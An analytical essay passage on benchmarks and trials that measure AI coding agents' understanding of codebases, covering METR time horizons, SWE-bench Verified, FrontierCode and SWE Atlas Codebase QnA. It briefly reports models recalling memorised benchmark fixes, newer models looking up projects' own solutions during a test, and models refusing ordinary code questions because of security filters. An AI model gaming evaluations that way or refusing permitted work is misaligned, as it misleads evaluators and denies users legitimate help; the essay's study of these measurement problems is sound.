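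The two readings lead to very different estimates for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours in newcomers' time. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, that is equivalent to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of an insider's work. If they instead need a fixed 80 minutes more, it is equivalent to 10 hours 40 minutes. Both results are calculated rather than measured, and the second assumes that learning a codebase takes no longer for a 12-hour task than for a five-minute one. Greenblatt expected missing context to make models with horizons of 8 to 32 hours substantially less useful, although he did not think it would delay month-long tasks by much.

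### Giving models the missing context

Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, also attributed the contractors' extra time to onboarding. The maintainers had already learned their codebases over many months, and that knowledge helped them with each new issue. But he reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Newman, predicting that time horizons would soon rise faster than METR's trend.

Albanie argues that agents lack information that staff pick up over time, such as chat threads, plans, emails, past issues and records of earlier work. Companies have reasons to withhold some of it, including security, and much of it exists in forms made for people. Once companies supply this material, he expects agents to get at least most of the benefit people get from onboarding, and possibly more, because models read far faster than people and no employee can read 100,000 chat messages. He expects a sharp initial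 rise, then smoother growth as the most useful sources run out.

In the simple model, A could be minutes for an AI even where it is months for a person. This would undermine converting an AI's abilities into newcomers' hours, since those hours would include a lot of time that the AI does not need. The delays in the table above would also be too long. However, the argument assumes that the important knowledge is written down and that models can use it once they have it. METR's three models already had the code itself and still struggled with its context.

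Albanie also set up a prediction market on METR's next doubling time, and a later note on his comment, apparently about this market, reads "Resolved to YES, in light of METR's o3 evals." OpenAI's o3 did score above METR's long-run trend, but this does not support his explanation, because METR measured o3 on the same kind of self-contained tasks as before, without the emails and chat threads he had in mind. The horizon therefore rose faster for some other reason, and his claim about context remained untested.

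### Developers in codebases they already know

Better evidence about developers who know their codebases well comes from a randomized trial of whether AI makes them faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The repositories were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR's trial measured people working with AI rather than models working alone, so it does not give a time horizon.

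The developers listed 246 real issues they wanted to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they spent on each issue, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

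The issues took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differ by 34%, but the issues assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code. During the second half of the trial, developers rated how much experience they had with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on those that needed few references. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the simple model's prediction that a tool that shortens the learning helps little when the developer has already done it.

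Individual reports support this. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone saves a change to the project's history) for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another, using Cursor, found a helper function in their own project that they hadn't known about. So even after five years, maintainers don't know everything in a million-line codebase, and A is not quite zero for them.

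Screen recordings show that AI took over some of the reading. Developers who could use it spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor. Another explained that the model lacked the knowledge that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, and that this kind of knowledge was very hard to give it. This is a problem for Albanie's argument, at least where nobody has written such reasons down.

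The length of the issues also helps to explain the result. They took people who knew the code about two hours on average. If a newcomer needed even 80 minutes more, the average would be well over three hours on the scale METR uses for time horizons, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about one hour. The model would have failed at most of these issues on its own, so the developers had to supervise it closely and often correct it.

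Models have improved a great deal since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Some of the new developers worked in smaller and less mature repositories, so the returning developers' results better indicate how AI affects people who know a large codebase well.

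Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

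The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown was too pessimistic an estimate for these developers' work as a whole. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for differences between tasks and developers. This estimate uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure and is not meant as a best guess.

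More recent figures are self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs. The survey did not separate out people working in codebases they knew well. Participants in the first trial had also overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, presumably the most familiar with that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

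## SWE-bench Verified: automated tests against maintainers' judgement

METR notes that the slowdown in its first trial was surprising partly because the best models at the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether agents can fix real bugs. A fix succeeds on the benchmark if it passes automated tests, whereas the developers in the trial had to satisfy their projects' reviewers. METR has since had maintainers review agents' fixes from the benchmark, and some of the maintainers' objections were about how well a fix fit the rest of the codebase.

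### Real issues and hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is an issue that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, evaluators then run two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent has solved the problem. The other passed before and after the fix, so it checks whether the agent has broken anything else.

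OpenAI selected these tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, because many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. If any reviewer found that the issue was too vague or that valid solutions would fail the tests, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks.

The filter made the benchmark fairer, but it also reduced how much an agent needs to know about a project. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that a developer with more context might have solved some of the unclear issues. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the remaining tasks as bug fixes, with an average of 1.87 functions to change. An agent still has to find those functions in a large codebase, but it rarely has to understand how the whole system works.

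### How long the fixes should take

The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced engineer who had already had "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". The estimate covers understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code. It therefore includes the time needed to understand the code for a particular issue, but not the first few hours of learning the project. This engineer starts out knowing the codebase better than METR's contractors, but far less well than a maintainer.

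| Time label | OpenAI's example | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 min | Adding some checks to a function | 39% | 5 |
| 15 min to 1 h | A small change that needs some thought | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 h | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 h | An obscure issue that needs a lot of research | 3 tasks | – |

The shares and line counts come from Brand and Denain. About nine in ten tasks are labelled as taking an hour or less, so the benchmark provides little evidence about longer work.

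The reviewers guessed at the labels, assuming that the engineer would succeed. They had also studied the original fix first, which may have made the problems look easier than they would to someone who had only read the issue.

METR had engineers fix six of the tasks as a check for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The four labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, compared with about four for the label if it is read as a range from 1 to 15 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that the sample is tiny and that it is unclear how well the engineers knew the repositories. If the repositories were new to them, the engineers may have spent part of the extra time learning the code, which the labels don't count.

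### Four maintainers review the fixes

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models and 47 by people, covering 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each pull request, although they may have guessed in some cases. For each, they decided whether they would merge it, gave their main reason if not, and rated how close it was to being mergeable.

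The human pull requests were the original fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. Much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready to merge. METR treats 68% as the most anyone could expect and divides the models' merge rates by it, so a raw merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

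On this adjusted scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects unusually demanding project standards or one maintainer's strictness.

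METR then used the benchmark's time labels to fit 50% time horizons, as it does with its own tasks:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR says that automated tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold. It is confident that passing tests gives much longer horizons than satisfying maintainers, but the horizons in minutes are unreliable. The labels cover such a narrow range that METR had to extrapolate, and its timings suggest that the shortest labels are too low. METR also appears to have fitted the maintainers' raw decisions without adjusting for the 68% baseline. If so, part of the sevenfold difference is due to the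 maintainers' strictness, since they would also have rejected about a third of the human fixes.

These horizons can't be compared directly with those from METR's main suite either. GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes on the main suite but 39 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, even when scored by the automated tests.

The study gives only weak evidence about progress. Adjusted merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that merge rates did not improve at all during 2025. A flat line predicted them better than METR's rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But this comparison used only five models, and commenters objected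 that the sample mixed flagship models with cheaper ones and ended before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, when many users noticed a jump in quality.

### Which rejections show poor understanding

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: it failed to solve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Low quality included code that was too verbose or did not follow the project's standards.

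Breaking other code is the clearest sign of poor comprehension, since predicting the effects of a change is part of understanding a codebase. A failure to solve the issue is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misunderstood the code, misread the issue or made a logic error. Poor code quality is also ambiguous. An agent that ignores a project's conventions has either not learned them or not applied them, while an agent that writes twice as much code as necessary may still understand the project well. METR doesn't break the quality rejections down further, so readers can't tell from the study what share of all rejections came from poor understanding.

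The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely improved the overall merge rate, though many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, which helps to explain why its horizon drops from 39 minutes to two. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many rejections were for basic functional errors, so the maintainers were not objecting only to style.

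The merge rates measure what agents worked out about a project without help. Each agent submitted one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise theirs after feedback. If an agent rewrote a function the project already had, a reviewer's comment pointing this out would often be enough for the agent to fix it. Better instructions might also have raised the merge rates, and METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code.

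The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The fixes came from a single, older scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade in February 2026 significantly improved models' scores, but METR used runs from before the upgrade. METR guesses that a better scaffold would raise test scores and merge rates about equally.

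### An earlier comparison on larger changes

METR had found a similar gap in August 2025 on 18 issues from its first developer trial. The original fixes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. According to METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged as they were.

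Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. These are mostly signs of unfinished work, and an agent could leave work unfinished even if it understood the code well. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. The estimates are very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers.

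Two of the examples reveal more about comprehension. In one, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting characters such as emoji. The codebase already had a function that counts such characters, but the agent wrote its own code to find where they begin and end. Its code worked and passed every test, so only a reviewer who knew the project, or compared the change with the original, would notice the duplication.

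The other task was to add support for a new way of naming data types to Hypothesis, a testing library. Users can register their own rules for generating examples of a type, but the agent's code ignored those rules, and two hidden tests failed. Automated tests can therefore catch a misunderstanding that changes how the program behaves if someone has written a test for that behaviour, but not one that only makes the code harder to maintain.

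METR considers the 38% pass rate consistent with the model's one-hour horizon on its standard tasks. But the 1.3-hour average is how long maintainers took, and a newcomer would presumably need longer, so the model did better than its horizon predicts. METR suggests in a footnote that these issues should instead be easier than standard tasks of the same length, because the people timed knew the code. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that contractors took several times as long as maintainers.

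### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. For example, a solution to one task could pass only if it named a new function `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue did not describe.

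This comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit were sound. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If the flawed tasks could not be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. An agent that remembers a fix can pass without understanding the code around it. OpenAI does not say how many tasks this affects.

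The audit also calls into question the assumption in METR's maintainer study that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue, but it had not chosen the changes at random. If the tests wrongly failed more good changes than this check suggests, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points. The gap is unlikely to disappear, because maintainers rejected so many of the changes that passed.

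OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Epoch AI now marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed".

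### Building maintainers' standards into the test

FrontierCode is meant to grade what maintainers care about without asking them to review every change. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria for each task and marked some as "blockers", meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

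Some criteria test comprehension more directly than SWE-bench Verified does. For instance, an agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that the agent has identified the faulty behaviour. Other criteria require the agent to change only the relevant parts of the codebase. A language model grades qualities such as readability and adherence to conventions.

In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. This works today, but the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function prints. The project's maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the change. The model may have failed to foresee the problem, or it may have understood the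 code and not considered future changes important.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses more projects and larger changes. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a related part of the code that the request doesn't mention. Cognition reports these scores, using the best setting for each model:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
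|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost 9 to 11 points on the harder version, while most of the others lost more than 20. This suggests that the leaders are better at making large changes in unfamiliar code or at meeting unstated requirements, but Cognition changed too many things at once to tell which.

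Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% means that at least that proportion of its solutions passed every blocker. The score is not the rate at which it produced mergeable code, because solutions that pass can still lose points on other criteria. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Cognition gives no scores for human contributors, so there is no equivalent of METR's 68% baseline. It has kept the tasks private, which makes models less likely to have memorised the answers but makes the results harder to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition and rates the benchmark "Not enough info". Nobody can convert the scores into a time horizon, because Cognition has not published how long the tasks take people. The 40 hours per task that it advertises is the time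 maintainers spent creating each one.

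## Questions about how a codebase works: SWE Atlas Codebase QnA

SWE-bench Verified and FrontierCode score an agent on the change it makes to a codebase, so readers have to infer how well it understood the code. Codebase QnA, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, instead tests agents with 124 questions about how software works, drawn from 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. The agent explores a copy of the project, runs the software and writes an answer, and it fails automatically if it leaves any change in the code. The benchmark is part of the SWE Atlas suite, which also tests agents on writing tests and on refactoring (reorganising code while keeping its behaviour the same).

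### How Scale writes the questions

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, describes how professional engineers first spend considerable time learning how a project works. They then write questions in the style of a developer talking to a coding agent. They deliberately leave the questions underspecified, so the agent has to work out for itself where to look. The questions fall into five categories:

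| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and system design | 35% | How a mail server retries when the receiving server doesn't respond |
| Root-cause analysis | 30% | Why Scapy, a tool for building network packets, matches replies from one gateway to probes sent to another |
| Code onboarding | 23% | How a command typed in one terminal reaches a running copy of kitty, a terminal program |
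| Security | 9% | What limits exist when someone points TruffleHog, which searches for leaked secrets, at an internal address |
| API and library use | 3% | Whether Scapy recalculates a packet's checksum after its contents change |

Most of these questions require the agent to connect several parts of a codebase. *Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?* (Siegel, 2026) explains that to answer the onboarding question, an agent has to trace the command through C and Python code, then check the result by running the program.

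The questions are a weaker test of whether an agent understands why developers made their choices. According to *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), Scale deletes each project's history to stop agents from finding answers in later changes. This also removes one of the few written records of the developers' reasons.

### From a question to a full answer

One architecture question concerns maddy, a mail server. Someone sets `max_tries`, the limit on delivery attempts, to a small number and sends a message to a server that never responds. The agent has to describe the sequence of connection attempts and how long each one takes to time out. It also has to identify which log entries mark a retry and which mark the final decision to bounce the message (return it to the sender).

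A full answer therefore needs the number and order of the attempts, the duration of each timeout, and the log entries for a retry and for the bounce. The agent can get some of this by reading the code that queues outgoing mail, checking whether the limit includes the first attempt, and looking up the timeout setting. The surest way to get exact timings is to start maddy, point it at a fake server that never replies, send a message and read the log. A maintainer might remember the design but would probably still run the software before stating exact times.

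Experts turn each correct answer into a rubric, a list of separate claims to check. Scale Labs reports an average of 12.3 items per question, while Raghavendra and colleagues report 10.5. Three experts review each rubric, and Scale keeps only the items that a majority supports. A rubric can also list false claims that an answer must avoid, according to the dataset description in Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA*. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 then checks an AI's answer against each item, and the answer passes only if it satisfies all of them.

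Raghavendra and colleagues include a complete rubric for a question about Grafana, a monitoring platform. A newcomer asks how its alerts behave when the system falls behind and a data source starts to time out. Some of the 11 items test knowledge of mechanisms, such as how Grafana chooses which alert rule to evaluate next and what happens when it cancels an evaluation halfway. Others require observations, such as pauses in the output under load. The last item requires the agent to describe how Grafana retries a failed evaluation, which the newcomer never explicitly asks about, so an agent could answer everything in the question and still fail.

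This strict rule makes scores look low. If an agent had a 90% chance of satisfying each of 12 items, independently of the others, it would pass only 28% of the questions. At 95%, it would pass 54%.

A failed answer can also show a good deal of understanding. One question is why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database in which two contacts shared a reply address, sent four test replies and showed how a reply could reach the wrong person. It found the cause but failed the question because it never tested a reply that matched no contact.

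### Scores from March to October 2026

When Codebase QnA came out in March 2026, the best score was 31.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, according to the release version of Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*. By October, the best score was 63.2%. The table shows how successive models did on the later leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly higher score:

| Model | Scaffold | Questions passed |
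|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| GLM-5 | mini-SWE-agent | 20.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 8.2% |
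| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 47.0% |

The scores have margins of error of about ±5 percentage points. Scale calculates these as if the three attempts at each question were independent, so the true margins are wider. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may therefore be due to chance, but the doubling of the best score since March is far too large to be. If every question had 12 independent items, a rise from 31.5% to 63.2% would mean the share of items satisfied rose from about 91% to 96%. On that assumption, the newer models mostly leave fewer gaps in answers that were already largely right.

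The last four rows are harder to compare with one another because the models had different step limits. On 28 July 2026, Scale Labs raised the limit in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the command line, from 250 steps to 500 for newer models. GLM 5.2 had 500 steps and Gemini 3.8 Flash presumably did too, while the older models had 250. The higher limit probably explains only part of the improvement, because Scale AI found in March that for most models fewer than 15% of attempts ended without an answer, and running out of steps was only one of several causes. However, that figure comes from a different scaffold, and an agent with more steps may also investigate further before answering.

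Refusals also lower some scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 39.0%, well below Claude Opus 4.8, because the questions often triggered its security filters and Scale counts a refusal as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem. The leaderboard marks GPT-6 Astra with the same asterisk, so its score may be too low as well.

*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports a steeper rise for Anthropic's Opus models, from about 17% to 49% in eight months. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that this comparison used only 30 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the last model in that series, scored 40.3% on the full set, so the 30 questions seem easier than the rest.

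The benchmark measures skill at running experiments as well as comprehension. When Scale AI let Claude Opus 4.6 search and view files but not run commands, its score fell from 29.0% to 16.1%. Raghavendra and colleagues also had a model classify the rubric items that the strongest agents failed. For Claude models, 46% of these failures were due to missing evidence from running the software. The agent had often explained the code instead, and some of those explanations may have been correct.

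Cheating could become a problem too. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page for the test-writing benchmark reports that newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up the projects' own solutions, so Scale changed that dataset. The engineers wrote the Codebase QnA questions from scratch, so the projects contain no ready-made answers. But Scale has published the reference answers and rubrics, which an agent with internet access could find.

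### Other tests based on questions

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Answering a question requires, on average, code from about nine functions in three files. A language model grades each answer, giving up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. The highest score was 70.8 out of 100, from GPT-5.1 in the OpenHands agent framework. Because clarity and coherence earn as many points as correctness and completeness, a well-written answer can score fairly well even if it gets important facts wrong.

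*RepoProbe* uses 500 questions that developers asked on the GitHub discussion pages of 50 projects, which average 380,000 lines of code. Each answer can earn ten points, nine of them for specific facts. GPT-5.2 earned the most points, 62.7% of the total, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of perfect answers, 27.5%. That share is fairly close to Opus 4.6's 33.3% on Codebase QnA, where only complete answers count.

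The grading method has a large effect on such scores. RepoProbe graded GPT-5.2 at 76.3% with its own checklist and 91.3% with a prompt based on SWE-QA's. Repeated gradings also varied about twice as much with the SWE-QA method. A score of 70% on one test therefore doesn't indicate better comprehension than 60% on another.

The tests also give different results on whether GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2. It scored slightly lower on RepoProbe, at 60.4%, but far higher on Codebase QnA. One possible reason is that RepoProbe ran every model in Anthropic's Claude Code, whereas Scale ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own scaffold.

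Raghavendra and colleagues report no human score or time for Codebase QnA. Engineers learned each project before writing questions, and their hours could have given a rough figure if Scale had recorded them.

### Turning a score into a matching time

An evaluator could convert a model's score into the time a person would need to study the codebase to score as well. The closest precedent is METR's RE-Bench, which compared people and agents at several time budgets. A comprehension test could likewise give people set amounts of study time and measure their scores.

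The evaluator would recruit developers who had never seen the project and randomly divide them into four groups. The groups would study it for 1, 4, 16 or 40 hours, with the same files and the same ability to run the software as the agent. They would see the questions only after their study time ended, and all would have the same short period to answer. If people saw the questions at the start, they would read only the code they needed, and the result would measure how long the task takes rather than how long it takes to learn the codebase.

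Suppose the groups got the following average scores. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Study time | Average human score |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 4 hours | 22% |
| 16 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 52% |

A model that scores 46% falls halfway between the last two groups. If scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of study time between neighbouring groups, its matching time is:

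T = t₁ × (t₂/t₁)^((s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁))

Here s is the model's score, s₁ and s₂ are the human scores on either side of it, and t₁ and t₂ are the study times for those human scores. The model's matching time is 16 × 2.5^0.5, or about 25 hours. An older model that scored 31% would fall halfway between the 4-hour and 16-hour groups, so its matching time would be eight hours. The newer model's matching time is about three times as long, though its score is only one and a half times as high.

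A small error in a model's score can change its matching time a lot where the human curve is flat. With a margin of five points either way, about what Scale gives, the newer model's matching time could be anywhere from 17 to 37 hours. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the human scores.

### Cost, people and graders

With ten people in each group, the human participants would need 610 hours of study for a single project, or about 6,700 hours for all 11 projects in Codebase QnA. An evaluator could reduce this to 400 hours per project by testing the same ten people after 1, 4, 16 and 40 hours of study. But this would require four equally hard sets of questions, and Codebase QnA has only about 11 questions per project. People would also learn from answering each set, especially if they had to run experiments.

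Ten people per group might still be too few. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, each group's average would be uncertain by about nine points either way. A developer who had worked on other mail servers would learn maddy much faster than one who had not, so the evaluator might have to calculate separate matching times for different kinds of developer.

It would also matter whether people could use AI. METR allowed AI tools on RE-Bench and notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this may have raised the human scores. The effect could be much larger on a comprehension test, since a participant could ask a coding agent to explain the project. The evaluator would need to ban such tools or run separate groups with and without them.

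Automatic graders seem accurate enough to grade models' answers. Across 200 rubric items, Raghavendra and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, an automatic grader's scores on SWE-QA differed from a human panel's by an average of 5.2 points out of 100. Such differences would largely cancel out over many answers unless the grader consistently scored higher or lower than the panel.

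People's answers might reveal that kind of bias. Scale AI found that the experts' reference answers were shorter than every model's average answer, and that models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher. A developer short of time might leave out a fact that seemed obvious to her, and the strict rule would fail her whole answer. Her matching time would partly reflect how much she wrote. The evaluator could reduce this effect by showing participants a sample rubric beforehand and giving credit for each item.

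Finally, the best models might beat every human group. In the invented example, Claude Opus 5's real score of 63.2% would be higher than the 40-hour group's 52%, so the evaluator could report only that the model's matching time was more than 40 hours. Longer study periods would help if people kept improving, but newcomers might level off below the model's score even after several weeks. The evaluator would then need harder questions to find a matching time.

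## CABRA: separating understanding code from editing it

A matching time would show how well a model understands a codebase compared with people, but not how much a lack of understanding limits it when it changes code. This is hard to measure in real codebases because a bigger task usually needs both more reading and more editing. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), of Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, introduce a test called CABRA. It avoids this problem by generating artificial programs in which the researchers can increase one kind of difficulty at a time.

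### Programs generated from call graphs

Each program begins as a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. A generator gives every function a random operation on numbers, text or arrays, then writes the whole graph out as Python code. The agent has to change one part of the program and leave the rest alone. There are five tasks:

- delete every function that the program never uses
- pass a new parameter down through a chain of calls
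- pass a new return value up through a chain of calls
- run a slow function once, in a shared caller, and hand the result down
- work out a repeated value once, in a shared lower-level function, and hand it back up

Balepur and colleagues enlarge these tasks in four ways, each time raising one number from 5 to 200:

| What grows | What it is meant to test | How agents dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
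| Functions to edit | Following calls through the program | Scripts that parse the code and make the edits |
| Functions to leave alone | Finding the relevant code | Text search |
| Steps in a calculation that decides which of two branches runs | Working out what code does when it runs | Running the calculation |
| Separate instructions about each edit | Following instructions | No general shortcut |

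Each combination of task and method of enlargement has 20 programs for every pairing of six sizes and three data types. Unused functions can only be deleted, so the extra instructions apply to four of the five tasks. That leaves 19 combinations and 6,840 programs. A solution passes if it gives the right output for every function on 50 random inputs and meets any other rules of the task.

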